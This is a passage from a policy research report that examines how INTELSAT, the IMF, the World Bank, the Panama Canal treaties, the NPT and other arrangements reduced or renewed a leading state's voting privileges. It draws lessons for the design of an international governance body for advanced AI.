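COMSAT lost its role as INTELSAT's manager on a fixed timetable. It kept the technical and operational work under a contract that ended six years after the treaty took effect. The board had to recommend a permanent structure within four years, and the member states had to adopt one within five. A director general, who answered to the board, had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT from then on.

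COMSAT's term as manager ended in 1979, as planned, although INTELSAT had missed the January 1970 target for new voting terms by three years. One likely reason INTELSAT met the later deadline is that COMSAT's contract had its own end date. Stalling could not automatically extend the contract the way it had extended the interim voting terms.

### How far the American share fell

Washburn put the American share of use and ownership during the talks at over 50 percent. COMSAT's share was 23 percent by the mid-1980s, when INTELSAT had 109 members, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. The share had fallen 38 points in about two decades. The cap could not have caused the fall from 40 to 23 percent, because it had no effect below 40. That part of the decline came from traffic. Washburn said American use kept growing, but the other countries' combined use grew faster. At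 23 percent, the United States could no longer stop the other members from reaching two thirds of the votes.

The annual reset was more practical than a new negotiation because INTELSAT already had to record each member's use to charge for it. The members did not need to invent a measure or bargain over each cut.

The United States also gained more freedom to act outside INTELSAT, through a compromise it had resisted. The permanent treaty allowed members to set up separate international systems after consulting INTELSAT, whose findings would be only recommendations. The Europeans had wanted this for their regional satellites. In 1983 American companies applied to compete with INTELSAT, and President Reagan permitted competition the following year. Washburn pointed out that the treaty provided no sanctions, so the United States could go ahead even if the other members found that the new systems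 would cause INTELSAT significant economic harm. A leader that has lost most of its votes in an organisation may have less reason to protect it, although Washburn did not give this as the reason for the American decision.

### Why the United States accepted the loss

All sides in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, according to Forethought. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised their technology was not good enough. They accepted weak terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The United States promised those later talks because it wanted a quick agreement and control over the first decisions.

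The most important of those decisions was which type of satellite to use. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of medium-altitude satellites that would have served mainly developed countries. The American government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. These satellites needed simpler ground stations and suited a network that included developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. INTELSAT adopted geostationary satellites and achieved global coverage in 1969, so the United States had the kind of system it wanted four years before the new voting terms took effect.

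The United States also had power that did not depend on its votes, because it controlled the rockets that the other members needed. A 1965 White House memorandum prohibited launches from the United States of communications satellites outside INTELSAT, and Europe's first launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979. The United States could therefore give up its voting majority more easily, because the other members would still depend on it.

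These advantages make it harder to explain why the United States did not stall. The interim terms would have continued, and no replacement could take effect without American consent. According to Washburn, the United States did not stall because COMSAT's managers saw change as inevitable. INTELSAT had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and COMSAT expected its percentage to fall in any case. But COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to Washburn to regard the outcome as a personal defeat.

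Washburn was describing the result of his own negotiation more than a decade later, so he had some reason to make the concessions sound far-sighted. But the American paper of 1967 supports part of his account, because even before the first conference met, it offered a cap and votes based on use. Forethought's history suggests another reason for the concessions, which is that the United States wanted credit for sharing the satellites with the world, and refusing to share control would have undermined that aim. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's development to both technology and politics. Levy argues that, as the full potential of satellites became known, a single agency could no longer provide an adequate forum for the political interests involved.

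### How AGI differs from satellites

Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance in AI increases over time. A growing lead would also make a promise to renegotiate less valuable to other states. The 1964 agreement guaranteed the other members a conference but not its outcome, so their gains depended on a better bargaining position. If the leading AI state became stronger before such a conference, the other members would have to negotiate from a weaker position. The leader could demand better terms than it had at the start, or refuse to agree and keep the old ones. States that expect the lead to grow would therefore need the initial treaty to specify the reductions in the leader's voting power.

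INTELSAT's timeline also fits AI poorly. Its interim terms lasted eight and a half years, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months, and early decisions about AGI could settle far more than the choice of a satellite's orbit.

AGI would have greater military importance than communications satellites, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a small group, such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, was not a founder of INTELSAT. It attended the 1969 conference as an observer (*Assorted Documents, 1968-1969*, 1969). In 1971 it launched a separate organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. The states that accepted the American majority in 1964 were mostly friendly governments without a comparable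 system, so their acceptance is weak evidence that China would agree to similar terms for AI.

Allies have more to bargain with now than they did over INTELSAT. The United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought expects this leverage to win allies better terms but possibly to slow the talks, since Europe's weakness was one reason INTELSAT took only two years to set up. Allies could ask for a written schedule for reducing the US voting share at the outset, instead of waiting for a later conference. But they might also settle for less, because the benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having.

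Governments also had more control over satellites than they have over AI. The American government developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the specialised chips. A government that promised to share control of AGI would first need enough authority over those companies to keep its word.

Forethought concludes that these differences do not undermine INTELSAT as a model and that some make it more suitable. The conclusion is more convincing for weighted votes and a quick interim agreement than for the United States' later loss of control. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage. That problem did not arise in INTELSAT, because controlling a telephone and television network did not give the United States the means to overpower the other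 members.

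## Periodic reviews of votes at the IMF and the World Bank

After 1973, INTELSAT reset its members' shares every year according to their use of the satellites, without a vote. Members of the IMF and the World Bank instead review their voting weights about every five years, comparing them with the world economy and deciding whether to change them. The United States can still veto the most important changes in both organisations, although its voting weight has fallen a long way since the 1940s.

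### From the formula to the vote

Each IMF member commits a sum of money to the Fund, called its quota. The quota also affects how much the member can borrow and how many special drawing rights (SDRs) it receives. SDRs are a reserve asset that the IMF created to supplement countries' gold and foreign currency. Most votes are based on quotas. The other 5.502 percent are basic votes, which are divided equally among all members. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) explains that basic votes lift Namibia from 0.04 percent of the quotas to 0.07 percent of the votes. The United States has 17.4 percent of the quotas and 16.5 percent of the votes.

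The IMF's Articles of Agreement require the Board of Governors to review all quotas at least every five years. But the board has to propose a change only "if it deems it appropriate" (quoted in IMF 2026), so a review that changes nothing meets the requirement.

A review starts from a formula that gives each country a calculated share of the quotas. Members agreed on the current version in 2008:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

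Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a three-year average, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences and raises the figure for most poorer countries. Openness is a five-year average of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows vary around their trend over 13 years, as a sign of how exposed it is to shocks. Reserves are its official holdings over 12 months. The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's weighted total is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results to total 100 percent.

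The calculated shares only guide the bargaining. Members normally leave existing quotas alone and negotiate over increases, so shares change only if the total rises and some countries receive more than their old proportion. Members can divide an increase in proportion to existing quotas, by the formula, or by special awards to particular countries. In past reviews, they distributed an average of 70 percent of the increase in proportion to existing quotas, which does not change shares.

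A change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors. Governments must then consent to increases in their own quotas, and the United States needs the approval of Congress to do so. The United States can therefore block a change by voting against it, and can delay one it has already voted for if the change depends on American consent.

### How the veto survived a falling share

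The IMF's 1944 quota schedule gave the United States $2.75 billion out of $8.8 billion, or 31 percent. With basic votes included, it would have had about 28 percent of the votes of the 45 countries at the founding conference. The Soviet Union never joined, so the American share of votes was higher when the Fund opened. As new members joined and other economies grew, that share fell to 17.55 percent by 1999 and to 16.49 percent today.

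Under the original treaty, three fifths of the members, holding four fifths of the votes, had to accept an amendment. The United States would have lost its veto over amendments once its share of the votes fell to 20 percent. The threshold is now 85 percent of the votes, so the United States keeps its veto as long as it holds more than 15 percent.

The 85 percent rule began as a European demand, according to *The Historical Development of IMF Governance* (Mountford 2008), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office. In 1966 and 1967, officials from the IMF and a group of industrial countries negotiated the creation of SDRs. The European countries insisted that any allocation require 85 percent of the votes, which gave them a veto if they acted together. The first amendment to the Articles established SDRs in 1969.

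The second amendment, in force from April 1978, required special majorities for some 39 types of decision beyond the 18 that already needed them. It followed the collapse of fixed exchange rates and replaced many firm rules with looser principles. Mountford interprets many of the new majorities as safeguards for developing countries and Europeans, as groups, and for the United States alone, against misuse of the discretion this created. Developing countries, for example, obtained an 85 percent majority requirement for setting up a proposed council of ministers.

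The same amendment raised the threshold for future amendments from 80 to 85 percent. Mountford does not explain this change, so we can't assume that the European demand over SDRs was the reason for it. The change clearly benefited the United States, which in 1999 had enough votes to block an amendment under the new threshold but not under the old one.

The World Bank followed in 1989, raising the share of votes needed to amend the *IBRD Articles of Agreement* from 80 to 85 percent. An amendment also needs the support of three fifths of the members. The IBRD (International Bank for Reconstruction and Development) is the Bank's original lending arm, and the Bank's voting reviews mainly concern its shares. The United States had 16.34 percent of IBRD votes before 2008, so it owes its present veto there to the higher threshold too. The International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund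 for the poorest countries, still requires 80 percent.

In 2018 the United States did not plan to buy new shares in the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, so its share of the votes there was going to fall. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (Truman 2019) reports that the United States obtained an agreement to lower the share needed for a veto from 20 to 15 percent. It apparently did so to keep its veto with a smaller share of the votes.

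The rule also restrains the United States. In 1994 developing countries used it to block a proposal from industrial countries to allocate SDRs only to newer members. In 1997 the Board of Governors approved a compromise covering all members, but it required an amendment that was still not in force eleven years later because the United States had not accepted it.

### The reviews since 2010

The IMF's 14th review, which ended in December 2010, was the last to change quota shares. The American government had supported shifting shares towards emerging economies, and the agreed terms left the United States comfortably above 15 percent of the vote, but Congress did not approve them until December 2015. The quota increases depended on an amendment to the Articles that could not pass without the United States, so other countries could not pay for their new quotas until the amendment took effect on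 26 January 2016. The delay also pushed the end of the 15th review back to 2019.

By then the American government opposed any change. In December 2018 David Malpass, the Treasury official responsible for international affairs, told Congress that the IMF had ample resources and that countries could turn to other sources in a crisis. The 15th review closed in early 2020 without changing the quotas. Truman noted that European governments were content to let the United States lead the opposition, because a realignment would almost certainly have reduced their own shares. The American veto can therefore make other countries' resistance hard to see.

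The 16th review ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase in quotas, distributed in proportion to existing ones. The increase was meant to give the Fund more money without changing any member's share, so it did not threaten the American veto, but ratification still stalled. Members had until mid-November 2024 to consent, and the Bretton Woods Project (2024), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported doubts that the United States would do so in time. The United States had still not ratified the increase in April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). The IMF issued *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) in May.

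When the members closed the 16th review, they asked the IMF's Executive Board to develop approaches to realigning quotas by June 2025, including a new quota formula. The ministers' committee that advises the IMF moved the deadline to the spring of 2026 and asked instead for a set of principles, a change that the Bretton Woods Project (2025) called a downgrade.

The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the committee endorsed on 17 April 2026. They call for changes that are "pragmatic, gradual, transparent, inclusive, widely acceptable", and for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy. They also call for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, in a single review. They do not define excessive or set a minimum change, so a review that changed no shares would satisfy the limit. Under the last principle, all members should carry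 out agreed reforms promptly. When the committee endorsed it, the largest member had left the 16th review unratified for more than two years.

Developing countries have less reason than the United States to be patient, but they accepted the principles too. The G-24 (2026), which represents them at the IMF and the World Bank, called the principles "an important milestone" and urged timely progress on the 17th review. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques write in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* that the review is due to end in 2028. If it changes nothing, members will keep using the shares they agreed on in 2010.

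### What the formula would do to the American veto

Colodenco and colleagues at Boston University calculated what would happen if the members redistributed all quotas according to the 2008 formula. The United States would fall to 13.99 percent of the votes and lose its veto. China would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, also too little for a veto.

An actual review would probably not go that far, because the formula normally applies only to new quotas. The table's last column shows what the 16th review would have done if its 50 percent increase had been distributed entirely by the formula, based on quota figures from the Boston study.

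| Member or group | Votes now | Votes if the formula set all quotas | Votes if the formula set only a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 14.0% | 15.7% |
| China | 6.1% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.2% |

The United States could have let the formula distribute the whole increase and still kept its veto. If the calculated shares stayed the same, a second such increase would leave it with 15.1 percent of the votes. A third would take it to 14.7 percent, below the 15 percent needed for a veto, but with a review every five years that would take about fifteen years. Protecting the veto therefore can't fully explain why the 16th review left shares unchanged. The formula's other effects, especially the rise in China's share, probably mattered as well.

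Many poorer countries would have had their own objections. Under a full redistribution, developing and emerging economies other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point of total quotas. The poorest quarter of all members would lose about 0.6 points, and Latin America and the Caribbean about 1.5 points. Only 41 of the 153 developing and emerging economies would gain noticeably. A formula that gives more weight to large and open economies will not unite the other members against the leader.

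The Boston paper defines a politically feasible reform as one that preserves the US veto and the joint veto of the euro area and Britain, and does not give China one. It proposes a formula that weights GDP at 85 percent and variability at 15 percent, makes more use of PPP, and applies an exponent of 0.903, which favours small economies more. The quota share of developing and emerging economies other than China would rise from 32.0 to 36.2 percent, and the United States would keep its veto.

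This may be the best deal available, but a formula chosen to keep the leader's veto cannot also end it. Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr., formerly Brazil's executive director at the IMF, says that "veto power is used to protect veto power." In 1944, too, according to research that Colodenco and colleagues cite, officials started from a political agreement among the major economies and chose variables and weights that would produce it.

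### The World Bank's reviews

World Bank members have more ways to shift votes, but the results have been similar. The Bank has reviewed its shares every five years since 2010. Its members agreed on principles for the reviews in 2015 and on a Dynamic Formula a year later. GDP counts for 80 percent of the formula and contributions to IDA for 20 percent. The formula doesn't adjust votes automatically, because members have to vote to issue new shares before voting weights can change.

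Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, trace the results through documents and more than a dozen interviews, many with participants. Between 2008 and the reform agreed in 2018, China's voting weight rose from 2.78 to 5.71 percent. The American weight fell from 16.34 to 15.98 and then to 15.87, Japan's from 7.84 to 6.83, and Britain's from 4.29 to 3.73. The reviews moved votes to a rising rival, but the United States lost only about 3 percent of its former weight, while its allies Japan and Britain each lost about 13 percent.

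Later reviews shifted less voting power. The 2018 agreement moved only half a percentage point from advanced countries as a group to developing and transition countries as a group, compared with 4.59 points in the reforms of 2008 to 2010. Part of that half-point restored earlier gains that had been lost because some countries had not bought the shares they were entitled to. The 2020 review ended in 2021 with no change. Groups of countries with more than half of the votes wanted to stop there, while groups with just over a fifth wanted to continue.

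The World Bank's latest review compared 189 countries' shares with the formula and found 45 under-represented and 144 over-represented. Officials modelled 17 ways to change the balance. Ten used new shares, one used more basic votes and six used shares that the Bank had not yet allocated. Neither new shares nor more basic votes had enough support, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The Bank's board put off a decision on unallocated shares until after 16 April 2026, the deadline for countries to buy shares from the 2018 increase. Members did agree on measures such as training for board officials and more secondments from borrowing countries. The next review is due in 2030.

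The United States could not have blocked new shares alone. Issuing them requires 75 percent of the votes, so blocking them takes more than 25 percent. The United States, Japan and Germany together hold 26.8 percent. Vestergaard and Wade describe why each might object. American officials do not want China to gain more than marginally, and Japan does not want China to overtake it. The treaty reserves individual seats on the Bank's board for the five largest shareholders. Germany, France and Britain each hold one, but only Germany would remain among the five after a full realignment.

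Raising the number of basic votes would have needed an amendment, which the United States can block alone. One option would have increased them from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total. On present shares, that would leave the United States with about 15.5 percent of the votes, still enough for a veto. The report does not identify the opponents, so it does not prove that the United States blocked the change. But it does show that even a reform that preserved the American veto could fail to reach 85 percent.

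Another obstacle is that the Bank's treaty gives each member the right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its existing proportion. A realignment therefore requires the countries that would lose weight to agree not to use this right in full. INTELSAT's members had no comparable right to keep their old shares when traffic shifted, which helps explain why its annual reset could lower the American share so much.

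### Proposals to break the deadlock

Vestergaard and Wade propose replacing this right with a limit on how far a country's actual share can differ from its calculated share. By the 2030 review, the difference could be no more than 20 percent. Large shareholders would also have to contribute to IDA at least in proportion to their shares. They suggest that China would pay more in exchange for votes, and that the Trump administration might accept the deal if the United States kept its veto and the custom that it chooses the Bank's president.

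The proposal is for the World Bank, but the IMF's figures show how a 20 percent limit on the gap between actual and calculated shares could work. The United States has 17.4 percent of the IMF's quotas and a calculated share of 14.8 percent, which is within the limit. China has 6.4 percent and a calculated share of 14.6 percent, so its quota share would have to nearly double, to roughly 12 percent. If all other members gave up quotas in proportion, the United States would still have about 15.5 percent of the votes, just above the 15 percent it needs to keep its veto. Stronger protection for the poorest countries would use up some of that margin.

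Adding the limit to the World Bank's treaty would be harder than passing an ordinary amendment, because any change to the right to buy new shares needs the acceptance of all members. A single small shareholder could therefore block it. Even if adopted, the limit would not move any shares unless the treaty also specified what the Bank must do when a country exceeds it. If members still had to approve each issue of shares with 75 percent of the votes, the countries that object today could object again.

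Truman, by contrast, would make the American veto safer. If the United States refused to change its position in the 15th review, other IMF members could offer to raise the voting threshold from 85 to 90 percent in exchange for a realignment. The United States would then keep its veto until its voting share fell to 10 percent. Truman calls this a bitter pill for those who want a lower threshold, and considers it second-best to the United States dropping its opposition without such a concession.

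This trade separates the United States' veto from its rank, both of which it may want to protect. If it cares mainly about the veto, it could accept large cuts in its votes once the veto was guaranteed. But a threshold of 90 percent would also make it easier for China to obtain a veto. If the formula set all quotas, China would have 13.84 percent of the votes and a veto at once. If the formula set only the new quotas in two successive 50 percent increases, China would have about 10.4 percent of the votes, and a veto, after the second. The American government might well consider that worse than the present arrangement. Truman also mentions a proposal by the economist C. Fred Bergsten to accept this outcome openly, by giving the United States, the European Union and China equal quotas, each large enough for a veto.

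The United States could also let its veto lapse without any amendment by voting for a general quota increase and declining its own part, which would bring its voting share below 15 percent. Truman argued in 2018 that it should take this risk instead of making other members' increases wait for Congress. Malpass told Congress that the United States had opposed the same course at the World Bank.

### Reviews in a body for advanced AI

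The IMF's record does not show that a leader with a veto will refuse every reduction. The United States led a gradual redistribution towards emerging economies for much of the 25 years before 2018, according to Truman, and its own weight is far below that of 1944. It accepted these losses while it kept a blocking share, and it mostly stopped accepting them when the main beneficiary would have been China. A review can therefore bring the leader's votes down towards the veto line, but it is a poor way to take them past it. (Why the IMF has changed less than some other organisations is a separate question, which depends partly on what members can get elsewhere.)

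Reviews would probably shift votes even more slowly in an AI body than at the IMF and the World Bank. Countries at the IMF can offer money in exchange for votes, and the Fund needs larger quotas from time to time. A body that mainly restricts AI may have no similar need, so a rising member would have less to bargain with. Five years between reviews is also a long time if the leading state is months ahead, and the changes agreed at the IMF in 2010 did not take effect for another five years.

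Reviews give the other members an agreed measure of how far votes have come to differ from members' positions in the world economy. China can point out that its calculated share, under a formula the United States accepted, is more than twice its actual share. Such evidence helps members argue for change but has not been enough to win a vote.

A treaty could make better use of the measure by reversing the default rule. Suppose the calculated shares at the IMF took effect on the review date unless members with 85 percent of the votes agreed to postpone them. To keep the old shares, the United States would then need the support of members with another 68.5 percent of the votes. All the advanced economies together have only about 60 percent, so they could not postpone the change without help from developing countries. China could block a postponement if members with another 9 percent joined it.

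## Privileges that end on a fixed date

A treaty can also reverse the default rule just by setting a date, but the effect depends on what ends on that date. Suppose the leading state has a veto, the treaty names a day ten years away, and the members can't agree on anything when that day comes.

If the treaty ends the veto on a fixed date, the leader loses it unless it wins an amendment to keep it, so deadlock works against the leader. If the whole treaty ends unless the members renew it, deadlock frees all members from their obligations, which favours whichever side can best do without the body. If the treaty only requires a review, the leader keeps its veto until the members who want a change win one. A government could present any of these clauses to its public as a ten-year limit.

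### Privileges that lapse by themselves

The United States had run the Panama Canal since it opened in 1914. In 1977 it signed two treaties with Panama, and the main one set out how the United States would hand over the canal. The Heritage Foundation's *Panama* explains that this treaty took effect on 1 October 1979 and ended at noon on 31 December 1999, when Panama took complete authority over the canal.

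In the meantime, a US government agency, the Panama Canal Commission, operated the canal. The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977* (1977) gave it a board of five Americans and four Panamanians. Panama proposed the four Panamanians, but the United States appointed them. Congress also reserved one of the nine seats for an officer of the Defense Department, under the section of the US Code on the *Supervisory Board* (2020). The five Americans could outvote the Panamanians whenever they voted together.

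The five-to-four ratio held for as long as the treaty was in force, according to Country Studies, a series of country handbooks. American voting weight stayed at 56 percent for twenty years, then fell to zero in a day. The canal's management changed more gradually. An American administrator served with a Panamanian deputy until 1 January 1990, when a Panamanian became administrator and an American became deputy. Panamanians also made up a growing part of the staff, so by the time Panama got all the votes, it had people who knew how to run the canal. An AI body that transferred votes without training anyone outside the leading state could leave the new majority dependent on that state's engineers.

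American forces invaded Panama on 20 December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Twelve days later, on the date set by the treaty, a Panamanian took over as acting administrator of the canal. This is weaker evidence of American restraint than the final transfer in 1999, because the invasion had brought Panama's new government to office. Four American presidents held office between the treaty's signing and the final transfer, and some members of Congress wanted to keep the canal, but an extension would have needed Panama's agreement.

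The United States also kept what it most needed, a permanent right of passage. The *Treaty concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal* (1977) has no end date and keeps the canal open to ships of all nations. The US Senate added a condition allowing the United States to use force to reopen the canal if anything closed it. This permanent right made losing the board majority easier to accept. It also helped that the canal did much the same job in 1999 as in 1979. A leading AI state could not count on that, since the systems under the body's control in its twentieth year might have little in common with those in its first.

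A fixed end date for voting privileges can also work among many states. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, Germany once had 29 votes and Poland 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The Lisbon Treaty replaced these weights with a rule that a proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the members, which must together contain 65 percent of the Union's population. Poland threatened in 2007 to block the treaty and won a delay, so the old weights applied until the end of October 2014. For another 29 months, any member could insist on using them for a particular vote.

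Both dates took effect as written. Poland could insist on more time in 2007 because a new treaty needed every member's signature. After ratification, the same unanimity rule meant Poland would have needed every member, including Germany, to agree to extend the old weights. The case applies only partly to AI, because a leading AI state might well leave a body that was about to end its veto, whereas no member was going to leave the Union over its voting weights.

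### Why states limit the life of a treaty

Most treaties have a finite term, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), which uses a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

Unequal rules are also common. In a 2009 working paper with the same title, based on 142 of the agreements, Koremenos counted unequal procedural rights for members, such as different votes or monitoring powers, in 29 percent of the economic agreements and 32 percent of the security ones. These are separate counts, so they don't show how often an unequal right had its own end date.

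Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that under common conditions a limited term makes a state's promise more believable than a permanent one does, contrary to the usual view. When prices, technology or politics may shift who gains from an agreement, a permanent deal will probably come to hurt someone, and everyone knows that the loser will then be tempted to break it. With a short deal, each party can expect to want to keep it until it ends. About 60 percent of the 234 agreements in the full sample faced a high degree of this uncertainty. Koremenos (2005) reported that, in the sample, greater uncertainty and greater aversion to risk make a finite term more likely, while the cost of renegotiating makes it less likely.

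In an earlier formal model, from Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and can use what they have learned to renegotiate it. But outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, and the more noise there is, the less states learn from a trial period. With advanced AI, both the uncertainty about gains and the noise would probably be high. Nobody knows who would gain most from a joint body, which argues for a short term. But if the leader's economy boomed five years in, the members might be unable to tell whether the body had caused it.

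The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is the closest match to a shrinking vote. Exporting countries accepted quotas, which importing countries enforced, and each exporter's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. The negotiators settled the dispute by giving the agreement a fixed term. Members changed the quotas in the agreements of 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. Members suspended the quotas in 1989 and never restored them.

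Brazil presumably accepted this because it needed the system. It could not enforce the quotas without the importing countries, and as the largest exporter it had a lot to lose if the price collapsed. Expiry put pressure on Brazil that a state able to build advanced AI alone would not face.

The agreement's time limit also helped to bring in a powerful state, the United States, which disliked interfering with markets but feared that falling coffee prices would destabilise Latin America during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks the United States would quite likely have stayed out of an agreement without an end date.

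A limited term may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. It tests the explanation that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Easy subjects might also lead to both limited terms and quick talks, so an end date might not halve the time needed to negotiate an AI treaty. But even a modest saving would matter when the leading state is only months ahead.

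However, states won't all want the treaty to last equally long. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives up the chance to get better terms later when it accepts rules that make a treaty hard to leave. A rival that expects to catch up should therefore prefer a short treaty, and a leader that expects to lose ground should prefer a long one. If both expect the leader to pull further ahead, their preferences reverse.

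### When the members renew an unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other members gave up the right to acquire them, in return for help with civil nuclear energy and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Each of the five can also veto amendments.

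The United States and the Soviet Union wanted this arrangement to last indefinitely. Some industrial states without nuclear weapons, such as Italy and West Germany, objected, partly because they feared inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage. *The Continent of International Law* notes that governments were still negotiating the treaty's length six years after the talks began. They settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods.

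The terms of that decision favoured the weaker side. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so 90 votes would decide, and the five nuclear powers had no veto. The other parties could have extended the treaty by another 25 years and kept their leverage for a second conference in 2020. Instead, on 11 May 1995, the conference extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a 1996 target for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

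Many states agreed to make their own lower status permanent in large part because the end date threatened the whole treaty. Most of them had no plans to build a bomb but worried that a neighbour might. If the treaty had ended, the five powers would have kept their arsenals anyway, and the neighbours would have been free to start building weapons. Koremenos argues that the limited term was still useful, because by 1995 members knew from experience how the treaty divided the gains and could commit themselves with less risk.

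If a body for advanced AI set its limits on training dangerous models to expire on the same day as the leader's veto, states that relied on the limits might vote to renew both. If only the veto expired, those states could let it end without losing the limits.

France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under common rules. Its treaty had a term of 50 years from July 1952. Under the original text, many decisions needed the support of at least one member that produced a fifth or more of the community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, and the community's assets went into a research fund. The members had little reason to renew the treaty, because they could by then regulate coal and steel under the general European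 treaties. The case shows that a treaty can end on time after half a century, though here the members had built its replacement decades earlier.

### Promises to review, and a promise to withdraw

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have had a veto since 1945. Many smaller states disliked it, and the founding conference gave them Article 109 of the UN Charter, which provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. In the late 1940s Argentina asked the General Assembly to call such a conference to amend the veto.

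Article 109 also made a conference easier to call after ten years. If none had been held before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's eleven members could convene one, a rule that the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* restated in 1955. No permanent member could veto the decision to hold a conference. But any changes the conference proposed would need ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so each of the five could still block a change to the veto.

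Members held the vote that the Charter had promised on whether to call a conference. The US State Department wanted to agree to a conference in principle, leave the date and place open, and have a preparatory commission report back a year later. It ruled out a conference before 1957, partly because 1956 was an American election year. Few states pressed for an early meeting during the Cold War. In November 1955 the UN General Assembly's *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members* (1955) endorsed the idea and put off the date for at least two years. The UN Security Council's resolution 110 (1955) concurred by nine votes to one, with one abstention. The Soviet Union cast the vote against but could not block the decision. The UN has still not held the conference 71 years later.

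INTELSAT's interim terms also continued until the members agreed on new ones, but its other members had two advantages that the UN's smaller members lacked. The United States had to convene a conference, and its share of the traffic was falling.

The United States also promised to give up its oversight of the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr, and this promise did not depend on any conference. The United States had to approve any change to the list. In 1998 the Commerce Department announced that it would pass this role, by 30 September 2000 at the latest, to a private non-profit corporation, which became the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

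The United States still held its role when that date passed. The government renewed its agreements with ICANN several times, and in 2005 it said it would keep its power to approve changes to the root zone. Other governments complained but had no treaty to invoke, because the promise was only a statement of American policy. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of American surveillance, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role. It insisted that no government or intergovernmental body take its place.

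Even then the transfer nearly failed. For two years Congress barred the department from spending money on it, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 30 September 2016, exactly sixteen years late. The contract's end date helped, because once preparations were complete the government only had to let it expire. But the government could also have renewed it, as it had a year earlier. The government kept its promise when it decided that its special role was causing more diplomatic trouble than it was worth. Rivals of a leading AI state could not count on a similar decision.

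### Founders' votes in companies

Company law offers many more examples of privileges with end dates. In a company with dual-class shares, the founders' shares usually have ten votes each, while the public's have one. Some charters include a sunset clause that converts the founders' shares into ordinary ones. The clause may take effect on a fixed date, when the founders' holding falls below a set level, or when a founder leaves or dies.

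In their 2017 article *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that companies should have to set an end date for a founder's extra votes. Investors may sensibly give a founder control because the founder understands the business better than anyone, but that advantage tends to fade as the market changes or the founder ages. The founder may also sell most of the shares and keep the votes, and then bears little of the cost of bad decisions. Such a founder has a strong incentive to keep control even when the company would be worth more if the founder gave it up. Bebchuk and Kastiel would therefore end the extra votes after a set number of years unless the other shareholders voted to continue them.

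In *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), the legal scholar Bernard Sharfman opposed making sunset clauses compulsory. Any fixed number of years is hard to choose because some founders lead well for only three years and others for thirty.

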